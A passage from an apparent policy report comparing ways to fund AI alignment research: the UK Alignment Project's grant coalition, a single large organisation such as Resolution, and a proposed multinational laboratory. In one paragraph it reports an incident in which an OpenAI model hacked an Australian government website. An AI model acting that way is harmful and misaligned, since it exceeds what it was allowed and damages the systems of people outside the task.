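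| Selection | The leadership picks programmes after a three-month trial, with outside advice | One panel and board, but funders can add criteria | Partly |
| Staff | About 3,000 employees, plus partners elsewhere | Researchers stay with their employers, and UK AISI provides sponsors | No, left with UK AISI and the hosts |
| Computing | The laboratory owns one to five large sites | Companies give credits, and each project gets its own package | Partly |
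| Model access | The laboratory has the weights of the models it trains | Grantees use open models, or closed ones through an API | No, left with each developer |
| Security | Common rules, stricter for sensitive work | Hosts protect their own work, with dedicated hardware in special cases | No, left with each host |
| Control over results | The laboratory publishes, licenses or withholds models according to risk | Hosts own the results, the project gets a free licence, and some funders may restrict publication | Partly |
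| Commitment over years | Long-term pledges, like those at CERN | One round, and the second did not open as announced | No, left with each funder |

The Alignment Project fully pooled only its research agenda, which one partner wrote. The functions it didn't pool matter a great deal to researchers who want to study the internals of the most capable closed models, but hardly matter to an economist doing theoretical work on incentives.

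A joint laboratory needs long-term commitments from its members, which a grant programme can do without. Petropoulos and colleagues note that AI chips last about four years on average, so replacing €13 billion of them would cost more than €3 billion a year. They point to CERN, whose members commit to paying for at least seven years. If a large member leaves a laboratory, the others still have to pay for its buildings and staff, whereas the Alignment Project's other funders can make fewer grants if a government leaves after one round.

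A laboratory that trains models is also hard to start on a small budget. Juijn and colleagues argue that a half-funded one would probably produce inferior models that few people use, so the investment would return little. UK AISI could start the Alignment Project with £15 million and nearly double the sum later, because every extra £450,000 or so funded another project.

### Putting £27 million in proportion

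The first round's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times the roughly $12 million that Transformer counted for Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight grants in 2024. A government-led programme could therefore make a real difference in such a small field. But it did not triple the field's funding, because the $12 million is one donor's spending in one year, while the £27 million comes from many donors and pays for projects of up to two years.

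Other funding was also growing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the non-profit won commitments in 2025 worth almost as much as the Alignment Project's first round. Schmidt Sciences supports both FAR.AI and the project. ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, more than twice the coalition's total.

The firm part of Resolution's grant, $108 million, is three times the Alignment Project's first round, so one American charity can outspend a coalition of sixteen backers. The larger sum may not buy more research, because Resolution has to build an organisation from nothing, whereas a professor with an Alignment Project grant already has an office, colleagues and probably a permanent salary. Resolution also plans to spend heavily on computing. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, this will cover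 AI models that help with the reasoning and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs.

The funding gap is widest with the technology companies. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) every 26 minutes. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called the £27 million "a rounding error" compared with the money going into faster AI.

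The companies' $725 billion in capital spending shows how quickly the systems that need aligning are being built. It is a poor guide to how much alignment research should cost, because capital spending pays for things like data centres, which a proof hardly needs. Even 1% of it would be 200 times the first round, and there aren't enough experienced alignment researchers to spend that well. The companies' own spending on alignment would be a fairer comparison.

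### The case for many small grants

Shared grants are quick to arrange. The British government announced the first 60 grants less than seven months after it launched the Alignment Project. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend that the laboratory they propose take the same legal form as EuroHPC, a European body that buys supercomputers. They are impressed that EuroHPC started work ten months after the European Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023, and European auditors noted that it had struggled to recruit. A laboratory with 3,000 posts to fill could exist legally for years before it does much research.

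Rivals can also join a grant programme easily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS compete with one another, yet all four back the Alignment Project, because none has to show the others its models or accept a common contract. In a joint laboratory, they would have to agree on who owns the results and who may see what.

The best argument for grants is that they let researchers try different ideas. Juijn and colleagues argue that AI companies mostly copy each other's strategies, so their approaches are likely to fail for the same reasons. OpenAI similarly calls for "uncorrelated" work outside the companies.

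If ten teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and their success depends entirely on whether it is true, that chance is 10%, the same as for one team.

The Alignment Project funded varied work, from game theory to simulated particle physics. But its 60 projects are not fully independent, because UK AISI wrote the agenda and its staff rejected most of the applications before the final panel saw any. If they misjudged which problems matter, many projects could lose their value together. Sixteen backers running separate calls would have wasted a lot of applicants' time, but they would probably have made different mistakes from one another.

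A grant programme that can be set up quickly is also easy to stop, and the second round did not open as announced.

### The case for one large organisation

Resolution argues that a method can depend on results from several fields. For instance, a complexity theorist might prove that two AI systems in a debate gain nothing by lying if both play perfectly. The proof doesn't help if training never gets them to play that way. A learning theorist would have to work out how training leads the systems to play, and the complexity theorist might then have to change the rules of the debate.

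Two theorists on separate grants could each deliver what they promised without anyone checking that their results fit together. Researchers working in one building would probably notice a mismatch sooner. Research sponsors at UK AISI can carry ideas between projects, but a monthly call with each team provides only limited contact.

The founders also want to share the cost of security. They expect some of the newest models to stay out of general use for long periods, and think developers may refuse to share them with outsiders who can't keep them secure. A developer may also not be free to share a model if others have a say in who gets access.

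If adequate protection cost £1 million a year per site, 60 grantees at separate sites would need £60 million a year, more than twice the Alignment Project's total budget. One organisation with 60 researchers at a single site would need £1 million. The actual cost would depend on the model and the threat, but most small groups couldn't afford it.

Large organisations can also raise money more easily, since a donor would find it much simpler to give $1 billion to one organisation than to choose hundreds of small ones. Resolution set out to raise $100–150 million and would seek at least ten times as much if its early research went well. Most of the extra money would pay for AI systems that do research.

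Everyone in the organisation could end up thinking alike, a problem the founders criticise in AI companies. They plan to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over their own teams, but all the directors will report to Irving. He may be good at protecting ideas he disagrees with, but the researchers would have no second funder within the organisation.

The Alignment Project's record fits a narrower version of the founders' claim. Baines and colleagues completed a useful study of midtraining with funding from the project, and independent theorists have fixed a mistake in the theory of debate. Separate groups can evidently solve problems that someone has already defined well. Resolution, which started only in June 2026, is too new to show whether one organisation is better at finding and connecting those problems.

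Resolution also shows that one large organisation need not be a joint laboratory of several states. It has no government funder at all.

### The case for a joint laboratory

The argument for involving governments is strongest for research on the most powerful models, because foreign states may try to steal their weights.

Juijn and colleagues use a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American think tank. A system at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. Open research at the laboratory would need only levels 1 and 2, while sensitive work would need levels 3 and 4. Guards would inspect the data centres, few employees could handle the model weights, and staff would sometimes face integrity tests.

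A university department full of students and visitors can't work like this, and a funder can't ask 60 employers to vet everyone in their buildings. A joint laboratory could work this way and vet everyone on site. Its member governments could also decide together what is too dangerous to publish, instead of leaving the decision to whichever funder paid for the project.

The Alignment Project's published terms support part of this argument, since they don't offer grantees the weights of any closed model. But a joint laboratory wouldn't automatically have them either. Physicists go to CERN because it has accelerators they can't find elsewhere. In AI, companies own the best equipment and models, and Juijn and colleagues expect American companies to keep their lead in infrastructure.

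The laboratory would therefore have to persuade developers to hand over their weights or train comparable models itself. Training is expensive, and the models it would have to match keep improving. The 2024 plan provided for enough chips to compete with leading companies in 2026, so a laboratory approved now would need a new and probably larger budget. The laboratory would also become another developer of powerful AI. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to be able one day to advance the capabilities of the world's strongest systems. If its alignment research fell behind, the member governments would have funded another dangerous model.

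The laboratory's security wouldn't be perfect either, because level 4 doesn't protect against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Those states would surely be interested in a €31.5 billion laboratory. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might later need level 5.

A national institute can already do some of this work, as UK AISI's tests of unreleased models show. But when the Alignment Project launched, City AM reported that a lack of direct access to weights and training data limited the institute's tests. To get that access, it needs the developers' consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. With either, several governments could share a small secure site for studying existing models, at a tiny fraction of €31.5 billion.

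A laboratory also depends more than a grant programme on keeping particular people. Juijn and colleagues cite UK AISI's hiring of Irving as an example of a respected scientist attracting others to a public institution. He has since left and taken several colleagues with him. The 60 grants continue because the grantees work elsewhere, but similar departures could end a whole line of research at a laboratory.

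In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

### Whether grants change what developers do

Critics told City AM that Britain's voluntary approach "lacks teeth", and the Alignment Project's published terms don't contradict them. Grantees have to report every month and can lose their funding, but the terms don't require the companies in the coalition to give researchers access, adopt a method that works or delay the release of an unsafe model.

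OpenAI and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the coalition seven months before it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. The incident shows that a company can support independent alignment research while its own safeguards fail, harming another partner's government. It would be unreasonable to expect research grants a few months old to have prevented the hack.

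Membership may also improve a company's reputation cheaply. For $7.5 million, OpenAI appears on a government's list of partners in AI safety. Quinn wondered how seriously OpenAI takes the project, given that the company was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. That comparison isn't a fair measure of generosity, because a company can't spend its valuation.

A joint laboratory could set rules for its own models, but it would have no more authority over OpenAI than a university does. Only laws and binding contracts can force a developer to change. Research from either a grantee or a laboratory can help people write those laws and contracts. For example, a regulator who has read the midtraining study has a reason to ask for more evidence when a developer claims that training on documents about honesty has made its model honest.

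### Whether partners added money or replaced it

A partner's contribution adds to alignment funding only if the partner would not have spent the money on alignment anyway, and if no other funder spends less because of it. Readers can't tell whether either condition holds from the total in a press release.

OpenAI's grant, which followed Irving's public appeal, is the most convincing example of additional money. OpenAI says the grant funds more of the projects that UK AISI had already vetted. This is the donor's own account, but the timing supports it.

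Even so, the £5.6 million may not all be extra funding. If the British government would otherwise have found £2 million to fill part of the gap, OpenAI added £3.6 million to the programme. If OpenAI would otherwise have given that £3.6 million to another independent group, the field as a whole gained no extra money, although the money might have gone to better projects.

Canada's contribution looks more like existing money than new money, because it comes from CIFAR's own safety research programme, which would presumably have supported Canadian researchers anyway. The partnership may have moved some of that money towards alignment and saved CIFAR from running a separate call for proposals.

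The same could be true of ARIA and UKRI, since both already funded research with British public money. If either counted a grant it had already planned towards the coalition's total, that total rose without any increase in spending.

The central question is whether Britain spent less because its partners paid more. Answering it would require knowing the British contribution at the launch and in February 2026, and the government has published neither figure. If the contribution stayed at, say, £12 million while the total grew from £15 million to £27 million, the partners' money was probably additional. If it fell to £8 million, £4 million of the partners' money replaced British spending. The government's promise in October 2026 of another £120 million for UK AISI suggests that partners' funding hasn't led it to cut the institute's budget, but it is weak evidence about alignment grants.

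### From shared grants to deeper cooperation

Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, said at the Alignment Project's launch that making AI trustworthy needs "deep international collaboration", City AM reported. Shared grants could be a first step, because officials who have trusted each other's reviewers once may accept a common contract next time, and later share staff or a building.

Australia is the most promising example so far, because it agreed to do joint research with Britain after joining the coalition. But the two countries had worked together in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes since 2024, and might have signed the same agreement without the Alignment Project.

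Governments sometimes join large shared programmes without starting small. Canada contributed €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and Britain joined EuroHPC. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed both countries as founding members of a joint laboratory before the Alignment Project existed, choosing them for their researchers, money and safety institutes.

The partners' next steps would be better evidence of whether shared grants build trust. If the grants do, a second round should have larger government contributions, a single contract for all grantees or a promise to follow the panel's ranking.

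The people who ran the programme have moved towards closer cooperation faster than the participating governments have. UK AISI's alignment team had already worked with Timaeus, and Resolution describes that experience as one of the main reasons the two groups joined together. They now share an employer, a budget and a research plan, with funding from an American charity.
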